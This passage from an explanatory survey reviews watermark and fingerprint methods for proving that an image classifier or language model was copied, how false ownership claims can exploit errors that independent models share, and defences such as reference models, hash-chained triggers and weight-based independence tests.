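Preparing the images for the attack took between 9 and 19 minutes on one graphics processor, not counting the time to train the accuser's models. The accuser's own model can also be less accurate than the suspect's. On CIFAR-10, a model that was 75% accurate was enough to beat every mixed threshold against a suspect that was 86% accurate. The accuser does need data similar to the suspect's, so a model trained on rare private data is harder to target.

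Tests that compare models' outputs more broadly may be open to the opposite trick. Shao and colleagues altered photographs to make them unusually easy to classify, so that any competent model would label them correctly with high confidence and the outputs would look alike. Their evidence is mixed. With a method called ModelDiff, the altered photographs made independent models look more similar to the source model than the average real copy did. With another, Zest, independent models still looked less similar to the source than copies did. A third method, SAC, barely separated copies from independent models on dog breeds even before the attack.

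### The same weakness in honest trigger sets

Hard samples chosen in good faith and false claims both depend on what independent models have in common. A dishonest accuser looks for images with a much higher innocent match rate than the roughly 28% estimated for MAT on CIFAR-10.

The accuser may not need to alter the images. Meding and colleagues' thirteen networks all misclassified the same 7,000 or so ImageNet photographs. An accuser could run several models on such a collection and keep 100 photographs to which they all give the same wrong label. This reverses the filter for honest owners, which discards images that reference models match. A detector for adversarial noise would not flag the photographs, because they are unaltered.

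An honest owner could end up with a similar trigger set by keeping the images that practice copies match best and never testing innocent models. The judge can't always infer the owner's intentions from the images, but can measure how innocent models respond to them.

### Running the triggers on the judge's models

Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several independent models and run the accuser's trigger set on them. If these models also test as stolen, the judge rejects the claim. This check detects a faulty trigger set whether the accuser used transferable noise, carefully selected the photographs, or was honest but careless.

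The false claims in the table succeeded against thresholds that the judge had set with a different, honestly made trigger set. If the judge instead sets the threshold from the reference models' match rates on the accuser's actual triggers, those rates will reveal a set that misleads nearly every model. A suspect's 94% match rate is unremarkable when the reference models also match about 94%.

For this check, the judge must train enough suitable models, and an accuser may still find a way around it. Suppose a rival is known to fine-tune a particular public model. An accuser could prepare images that mislead models fine-tuned from it, and reference models trained from scratch would not reveal the problem. An accuser who files many claims could also learn how the judge's models behave and build triggers that don't mislead those models. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the number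 of claims or making each claim expensive.

The check also depends on dates. Without them, the accuser can query the finished suspect model and search for images that fool it but not other independent models. The accuser could thus use the search for conferrable examples to frame an innocent developer. The images would not fool the judge's reference models, so the suspect model would look stolen.

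A cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the official procedure would offer limited protection against bad faith. For a watermark, the accuser could still choose misleading images before the procedure begins. For a fingerprint, the proof would have to cover the training of the source model, which Liu and colleagues think would take an overwhelming amount of computation.

Developers could also try to protect themselves through adversarial training. In a CIFAR-10 test, this lowered the match rate of a false claim from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. Adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, and the accuser can respond with stronger noise. The 32.5% match rate is still above the mixed threshold of 29% for abstract pictures, so an innocent developer who trained this way could still lose the case.

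### Letting the judge choose

The judge could create the triggers instead of checking them. For abstract pictures, the judge would give the owner a trigger set to train on. For watermarks built from the model itself, the owner would first have to submit the model to the judge. Liu and colleagues point out that owners would then have to involve the judge for every model they deploy, although few would ever have a dispute.

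Fingerprints are easier to protect against a bad-faith accuser because they need no special training. The owner registers only the model, and the judge creates the triggers if a dispute arises. This doesn't work for DAWN, whose triggers come from customers' queries, or for dataset inference, where the accuser may have altered the training data beforehand.

For hard samples, it might be enough for the judge to choose the labels. The accuser would commit to the images, the judge would draw a wrong label for each at random, and the accuser would then train the source model on the labeled images. Liu and colleagues don't propose this, but the guarantee for randomly drawn labels would hold even if the accuser had picked the images in bad faith. The commitment has to come first, because an accuser who had already seen the labels could choose or alter images to fit them. The judge would also have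 to refuse requests for a new draw.

This protection would make real copies harder to recognise, because copies in Li and colleagues' ablation inherited random labels much less often than they inherited MAT's own labels.

### A signature that the images must spell

FIT-Print restricts what counts as a match. The owner registers a target pattern of 256 bits, such as a company logo, and adjusts faint noise on the test images until the source model's outputs produce that pattern. The penalty has the same form as in the multi-bit watermark, but the owner reduces it by changing the images instead of the weights.

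One version reads each bit from a pair of images. Let $x_i$ be an ordinary image, $r_i$ the added noise and $M$ the list of probabilities that the model returns. The bit is the sign of

$$\cos\big(M(x_i + r_i),\, M(x_i)\big) - \cos(\pi/8)$$

where the first term is the cosine similarity of the two outputs. If the noise leaves the similarity at 0.92 or higher, the bit is 1. The judge declares the suspect a copy if fewer than 31.6% of its bits are wrong. Shao and colleagues chose this threshold so that random bits would pass at most once in a billion tries.

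The method identified all 48 copies in the experiment, including 8 made by extraction, and raised no false alarms in 144 comparisons with independent models. IPGuard wrongly flagged 31% of those comparisons, and SAC 40%. But the 144 comparisons involved only 48 models, each tested against the fingerprints of the three source models it didn't come from. In two-thirds of the comparisons, one model was trained on flower photographs and the other on dog photographs, which makes them easy to tell apart.

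In a separate test, an accuser also optimised the images on independent models to make the false fingerprint transfer, but the independent models' error rates stayed above the threshold. Shao and colleagues attribute this to adversarial examples aimed at a particular answer generally transferring less well than those aimed at any wrong answer. Liu and colleagues found an exception on ImageNet, where their images aimed at particular labels matched 88% of the time, compared with 73% for the others. Spelling out 256 chosen bits is harder than producing one chosen label, but Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof of resistance to false claims.

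The one-in-a-billion figure also assumes that each of an innocent model's bits has an independent 50% chance of being wrong. When the service returned only labels, independently trained models got 37% to 40% of the bits wrong on average. At an independent 37% chance for each of 256 bits, about one innocent model in thirty would pass, although the experiment recorded no false alarms in this setting.

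The accuser also must not be free to choose the pattern. Shao and colleagues found that random-looking patterns work as well as logos. If the registry accepts any pattern, an accuser could run several independent models on some images, record the bits the models have in common and register those as a signature. Deriving the pattern from the accuser's registered name would prevent this. A thief could still make a stolen model produce the thief's own logo, so FIT-Print also needs dates. It relies on a trusted registry, which doesn't exist yet.

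### Triggers that nobody can adjust

Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ChainMarks*, take away the accuser's freedom to adjust the images. They generate the triggers with a hash function, which scrambles any input into a fixed, random-looking output and is practically impossible to reverse. Starting from a secret key $K$, the owner applies a hash function $F$ again and again:

$$B_L = F(K), \qquad B_{i-1} = F(B_i)$$

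Each output is a noise-like image. The labels come from the owner's digital signature, written as a number with one digit per trigger. For CIFAR-10, each decimal digit stands for one of the ten classes. In a dispute, the owner gives the judge the key, and the judge regenerates the images.

Changing a single pixel breaks the chain, so an accuser can't use Fan and colleagues' forgery or the transferable noise of a false claim. DAWN shows why the check has to be this strict. It also derives its labels with a secret key, but is designed to ignore small changes to an image. In Liu and colleagues' attack, more than 88% of the altered images kept their labels.

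Embedding the chain lowered accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. An accuser can still try many keys, so Choi and colleagues estimate how often guessing succeeds. They conclude that 14 matches out of 100 are enough on CIFAR-10, since guessing has less than a one in ten million chance of reaching that threshold.

That threshold looks much too low. Their unmarked CIFAR-10 model put 99.6% of random noise images into a single class. If that class is "frog", the model will match almost every trigger labelled "frog". The calculation assumes that each class appears ten times among the 100 labels, which gives about ten matches. But a random string of 100 digits contains any given digit at least 14 times in about 12% of cases, and an innocent model would then pass the test. An accuser who could try different signatures would need about eight attempts on average to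 find such a string.

If the digits are truly random, requiring 29 matches would bring an innocent model's chance of matching a single signature below one in ten million, however it classifies noise. The judge would also have to tie the signature to the owner's registered identity, so that the accuser can't keep trying new signatures.

Real copies often score well above 29. Marked CIFAR-10 models still matched 67% of the triggers on average across the attacks that Choi and colleagues tried, but they concede that the scheme can't withstand transfer learning or distillation. Like Adi and colleagues' abstract pictures, the noise images look nothing like a thief's ordinary queries. The chain lets a judge verify how the owner made the triggers, but it rules out hard samples, because a hash function can't produce a photograph of a horse with a dog's colouring.

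### Reading the probabilities with a key

An accuser can also tamper with the rule that turns a model's outputs into evidence. Dataset inference uses a small trained network for this step, and Liu and colleagues produced a false claim by manipulating both the images and that network. Hu and colleagues therefore gave TOPMark a decoder that needs no training. The secret key determines the two groups of classes, and the judge averages the probabilities in each group to read one bit per trigger. The same rule works whether the service returns three classes or ten, and averaging reduces the effect of moderate noise.

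The accuser can still cheat by choosing convenient images and bits, even though a fixed decoder prevents them from fitting the rule to an innocent model. Suppose almost every model for the task ranks "dog" second on certain photographs of horses. The accuser can register the bit for whichever group the key puts "dog" in, and innocent models will tend to match. To prevent this, the judge would have to draw the bits or run the triggers on reference models.

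A secret key is also useless if the test accepts wrong keys. *LineageMark* (2026) describes a watermark that the judge reads from a language model's weights, and compares it with an older scheme called ELLMark. In 200 attempts on each scheme with invalid keys, at the same threshold, LineageMark accepted one and ELLMark accepted 176. Under the older scheme, almost anyone could have invented a key and claimed credit for the model.

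## Does the same problem arise with language models?

Separately developed language models also make many of the same mistakes, so an owner who relies on shared wrong answers risks accusing an innocent rival. But language models allow some tests that don't depend on ordinary mistakes. They can memorise odd answers or whole texts that the owner plants, and many developers publish their models' weights, which can then be compared directly.

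### Choosing the same wrong option

Most of the evidence on shared mistakes comes from multiple-choice exams, where it is easy to check whether two models picked the same wrong option. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers from two public leaderboards. HuggingFace's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each.

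When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks among the wrong options. On HuggingFace, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Suppose an owner records 100 of the source model's mistakes on four-option questions, and an independent model also gets 70 of those questions wrong. At the Helm rate of 60%, 42 of its wrong answers would match the source model's. If it chose among the wrong options at random, about 23 would match. A judge who expected only 23 matches would therefore mistake 42 for strong evidence of copying.

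Some shared wrong answers have ordinary causes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) points out that models favour certain option positions, so a baseline that assumes wrong answers are spread evenly across the options is a poor one. In a small comparison of GPT-4.1 with Claude models, it also found a question where every model answered D but the official answer was B, so the answer key may be wrong.

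The overlap can be much higher on specialised material. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models in which those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Meding and colleagues, by contrast, found many photographs that all of their image classifiers got wrong.

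Newer models show the same tendency. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 agreed on wrong statements more often than chance predicts on all three of its datasets. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. That figure is harder to interpret because every forecast is compared with the same outcome, so two models that both forecast 50% for lack of information will have identical errors.

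### More capable models are more alike

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended error consistency to take account of which wrong answer a model gives and how confident it is. Their measure starts from the chance that two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \sum_{o} p_1(o)\, p_2(o)$$

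where $D$ is the set of questions and $o$ runs over the options for question $x$. They then correct for chance with the kappa formula. The expected agreement assumes that each model keeps its average probability on the correct answer and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong ones. If two models each put 50% on the correct answer of ten-option questions, they would agree 28% of the time by chance. An observed agreement of 40% would then give a score of 0.17.

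Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The models' mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups. Harder questions explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and using a different architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid it.

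Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. On Helm, their regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate, the prediction rises to 74%. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. On HuggingFace, the same increase in accuracy adds 5 points, sharing a company adds 7, and sharing an architecture adds 8.

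An owner might hope to avoid the problem by choosing reference models from other families, meaning other developers' model lines. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this changes. They gave 15 models from five families a set of claims to judge true or false. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a false claim with probability

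$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose each model accepts 30% of false claims. If two models' errors were unrelated, both would accept the same false claim 9% of the time. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for the models' text answers, this would rise to 14%, and each model would repeat nearly half of the other's errors.

They also used simple classifiers called probes to read the models' judgements from their internal activations. With one kind of probe, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted barely differed (9.8% and 8.9%). With another kind, pairs from different families accepted slightly more false claims together than pairs from the same family. So a raw count of shared errors is a poor guide even to whether two models come from the same family.

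Language models also make similar choices when there is no right answer. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, had 18 models pick the most important fifth of the sentences in 120 web documents. The selections of two models from 2024 overlapped by 0.056 more than the position and length of the sentences would predict. This excess was 0.178 for two models from 2026 and 0.040 for two human readers.

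GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival companies, had an excess of 0.203, while two runs of GPT-4o had an excess of only 0.101. A test that treated this kind of similarity as evidence of copying could therefore rate two rivals' products as more alike than two runs of one model.

### What counts as an independent model?

With language models, it is hard to establish that a developer made no use of the source model. Developers collect much of the same web text, and some of that text now comes from other developers' models. A rival's model can therefore learn from the source model through chatbot answers that customers posted online, even though the rival stole nothing, never queried the chatbot and did not know where the text came from.

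Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for common patterns in the output of 38 models from 20 providers. They collected answers to open-ended prompts and measured how well one model's answers compressed together with another's, since text with shared structure compresses better together than apart. After correcting for length and the mix of characters, they found that pairs with less shared structure also gave fewer identical wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The link was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after accounting for capability and similarity of meaning. Tieman and Markou suspect that models have converged through their training data, architectures and training pipelines, and potentially through distillation.

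An outsider may not know how two models are related. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, differing on about four out of some 3,000. Two closely related Llama models from Meta agreed on 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the Google and Writer models. The match could come from copying, an undisclosed but legitimate arrangement, or even a mistake in the leaderboard's records, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

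Researchers who want pairs of independently trained models often compare models from different developers, as Goel and colleagues did to reduce the effect of distillation and continued training. But these pairs may not be independent, because one developer can build on another's public model or train on its answers.

### Planting questions and answers

An owner can train the model to give answers that an independently trained model would not be expected to give, rather than rely on ordinary mistakes. Instructional Fingerprinting trains the model to give a fixed response to prompts that contain rare tokens (words or parts of words). HashChain uses ordinary-looking questions and picks an unrelated answer word for each with a hash function, much as ChainMarks uses one to generate its triggers for image classifiers.

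An independently trained model should then match the planted answers very rarely. If the owner asks ten such questions, and drew each answer at random from a list of 1,000 words, the model has about a one in 22,000 chance of matching two or more, however many mistakes it shares with the source model. The difficulty is getting the planted answers to survive in a stolen copy.

Xu, Han and Xing (2025), in *EverTracer*, tested both methods on models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They also tested ProFlingo, which searches for a string of text that makes the model answer a common-sense question wrongly, without training the model. EverTracer, the paper's own method, plants whole texts instead of answers. The table gives the success rates before and after a simulated thief fine-tuned the model on one of three public collections of instructions or conversations.

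| Method | Before | Falcon, after | Llama 2, after | Mistral, after | Llama 3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | 25–50% | 0% | 75–100% | 0% |
| HashChain | 90–100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ProFlingo | 92–100% | not tested | 74–100% | 65–77% | not tested |
| EverTracer, AG News texts | 97–100% | 72–90% | 76–79% | 18–89% | 19–38% |
| EverTracer, XSum texts | 97–100% | 82–93% | 96–98% | 15–94% | 91–96% |

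All of HashChain's planted answers disappeared. Instructional Fingerprinting did well on Mistral but failed on both Llama models, although Xu and colleagues used a lighter form of training than the original method, which may have weakened it. ProFlingo survived fairly well, but its strings look like gibberish, so a suspect service could easily filter them out. Deleting 5% of the characters at random also cut its success rate on Llama 2 to 26%.

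### Planting whole texts

EverTracer looks for signs that a suspect model has memorised certain texts. In the main experiments, the owner fine-tuned the source model on 100 news texts and, starting from the same base model, fine-tuned a reference model on 1,000 other texts from the same collection. The reference model shows how a model responds to this kind of writing when it hasn't been trained on the 100 planted texts.

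To test a suspect model, the judge makes ten altered versions of each planted text by replacing about 30% of its tokens. A model that has memorised the original should find it much more probable than the altered versions. Let $\log p_M(x)$ be the log-probability that model $M$ gives to text $x$, and let $x_k^+$ and $x_k^-$ be the altered versions. A score for the drop in probability is

$$s_M(x) = \log p_M(x) - \frac{1}{2K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ \log p_M(x_k^+) + \log p_M(x_k^-) \right]$$

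with $K = 5$. (The paper subtracts in the opposite order, which would give memorised texts low scores, although its decision rule looks for high ones.) The judge then subtracts the reference model's score for the same text:

$$\Delta(x) = s_{\text{suspect}}(x) - s_{\text{reference}}(x)$$

Suppose the suspect model gives the original a log-probability of −40 and the altered versions an average of −70, for a score of 30. If the reference model gives −65 and −75, its score is 10, and the difference between the two scores is 20. Without the reference model, the judge might mistake common phrases for memorised ones. On fine-tuned copies of Llama 2, using the reference model raised detection from 12–16% of the planted texts to 76–79%.

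The judge sets the threshold so that at most 5% of unseen texts from the same collection exceed it. The table gives the percentage of planted texts that exceed this threshold. The 5% is therefore a false alarm rate for texts, not for models. The paper has no table of results for independent models and reports only that unmarked models typically score near zero, with an AUC of about 0.5.

The design could still give a sound false alarm rate for models, by the same reasoning as for randomly drawn trigger labels, if the owner picks the 100 planted texts at random from a larger collection and keeps the choice secret. A developer who never used the source model can't have favoured the planted texts over the unseen ones, even by training on the whole collection. For that developer's model, about 5 of the 100 planted texts should exceed the threshold. The chance of 15 or more is about one in 7,000,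 provided the judge has enough unseen texts to set the threshold accurately. Even the 15% in the table, EverTracer's weakest result after fine-tuning, would then be fairly strong evidence.

The method works only if the suspect service returns the probabilities of individual tokens. The service can also interfere with detection by altering the queries. Deleting 5% of their characters reduced detection on Llama 2 from 98% to 49%. Pruning the stolen model left between 13% and 72% of the planted texts detectable. All the tests of altered models started from the stolen weights, so they don't show whether a model trained only on the source model's answers would have memorized the planted texts. Training on the answers to a thief's ordinary queries would do little to teach it those texts.

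Any test through queries also assumes that the service is running the same model each time. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, examined the configuration identifiers that OpenAI returns with its answers. They made 69,600 observations of six model names over two months, and none of the names reliably stayed with one configuration, including those with a fixed date. A new configuration may not change the answers much, but an accuser should still save the full responses with their dates, since the suspect model may have changed by the time a judge repeats the test.

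### Comparing the weights

If both sets of weights are available, the judge can ask whether the two models began training from separate random starting points. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. With $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ for the two models' weights, the null hypothesis is that they are statistically independent:

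$$H_0: \theta_1 \perp \theta_2$$

Two models that start from separately drawn random weights satisfy it, even if their developers then train them on exactly the same data.

The test works because the order of the units in a network layer is arbitrary. If someone swaps units 17 and 203 along with all their connections, the network gives the same answers. A fine-tuned copy normally keeps the original order, so its unit 17 still resembles the original's unit 17. If the model was trained independently, any resemblance between units in the same position is a coincidence, and a shuffled version of that model would resemble the original just as well.

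The judge therefore shuffles one model's units $T$ times and measures how similar each version is to the other model. Leaving ties aside, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled versions at least as similar as the original}}{T + 1}$$

If the original order gives a closer match than all 99 shuffled orders, $p$ is 0.01. This is the same ranking argument used with reference models, but a shuffle takes almost no time, while each reference model has to be trained. A faster version of the test pairs each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model and checks whether the pairs preserve the order. It can give far smaller p-values without more shuffling.

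If the models are independent, a p-value of 0.01 or less occurs at most 1% of the time. This guarantee holds whatever data the developers used. It requires one model's training to treat all units alike, as common training algorithms do, but requires nothing of the other model, so an owner can rely on it without trusting the suspect's developer.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 public models that share one of the Llama architectures. The test identified all 69 related pairs, including Llama 2 and its descendant Llemma, which had trained on a further 750 billion tokens. Comparing the models' output probabilities was much less reliable. By that measure, Llama 2 was closer to the independently trained Amber than to its own descendant CodeLlama.

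They also ran the control that causes so much trouble for dataset inference, training two models with the same architecture on the same data and changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Four versions of the test, each run at four stages of training, gave p-values between 0.027 and 0.93, and one value as low as 0.027 is not surprising among sixteen.

A thief who knows about the simple test can defeat it by shuffling the units of the stolen model, so Zhu and colleagues built a second test. In many language models, each unit in certain layers combines two signals, and shuffling has to keep the two together. The judge pairs up the units of the two models twice, once by each signal, and checks whether the pairings agree. This test has no exact guarantee, but its results on the 141 independent pairs were spread about as evenly as genuine p-values would be. It still detected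 the relationship after the researchers replaced and retrained individual layers, and it identified which layers of a smaller Llama model came from a larger one.

A tiny p-value shows that two models share an origin, but not that either was stolen. If two companies separately fine-tune the same public model, their models will fail the independence test too. The p-value also doesn't show which model came first, so the judge still needs dates, licences and perhaps a comparison with the public base model.

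### From a leaked model to allegations of distillation

Zhu and colleagues used the weight test to compare Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, with Meta's Llama 2-70B, and got a p-value below $10^{-307}$. As controls, they tested two independently trained models with the same architecture, Llama 3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, and got p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. The shared architecture therefore can't explain the result for Miqu.

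Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had already commented publicly on the leaked model in 2024, and Zhu and colleagues cite him on its origin, so the case is more a test of the method than a disputed accusation. Meta also released Llama 2 for others to build on, so descent from it is not in itself evidence of theft.

The weight test can't show whether the distillation campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI alleged in 2026 took place. It is designed to count a model as independent if it started from its own random weights, even if its developer trained it on another model's answers. An accused laboratory could publish its weights and pass the test whether or not the allegation was true.

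Comparing behaviour would be more relevant, but the accuser would have to show that the suspect resembles the source model more than other recent models of similar ability do. Those other models may have learned from the source model's answers on the web. If so, they would resemble it more than independently trained models would, and a judge who relied on the comparison could clear a laboratory that had distilled the source model.
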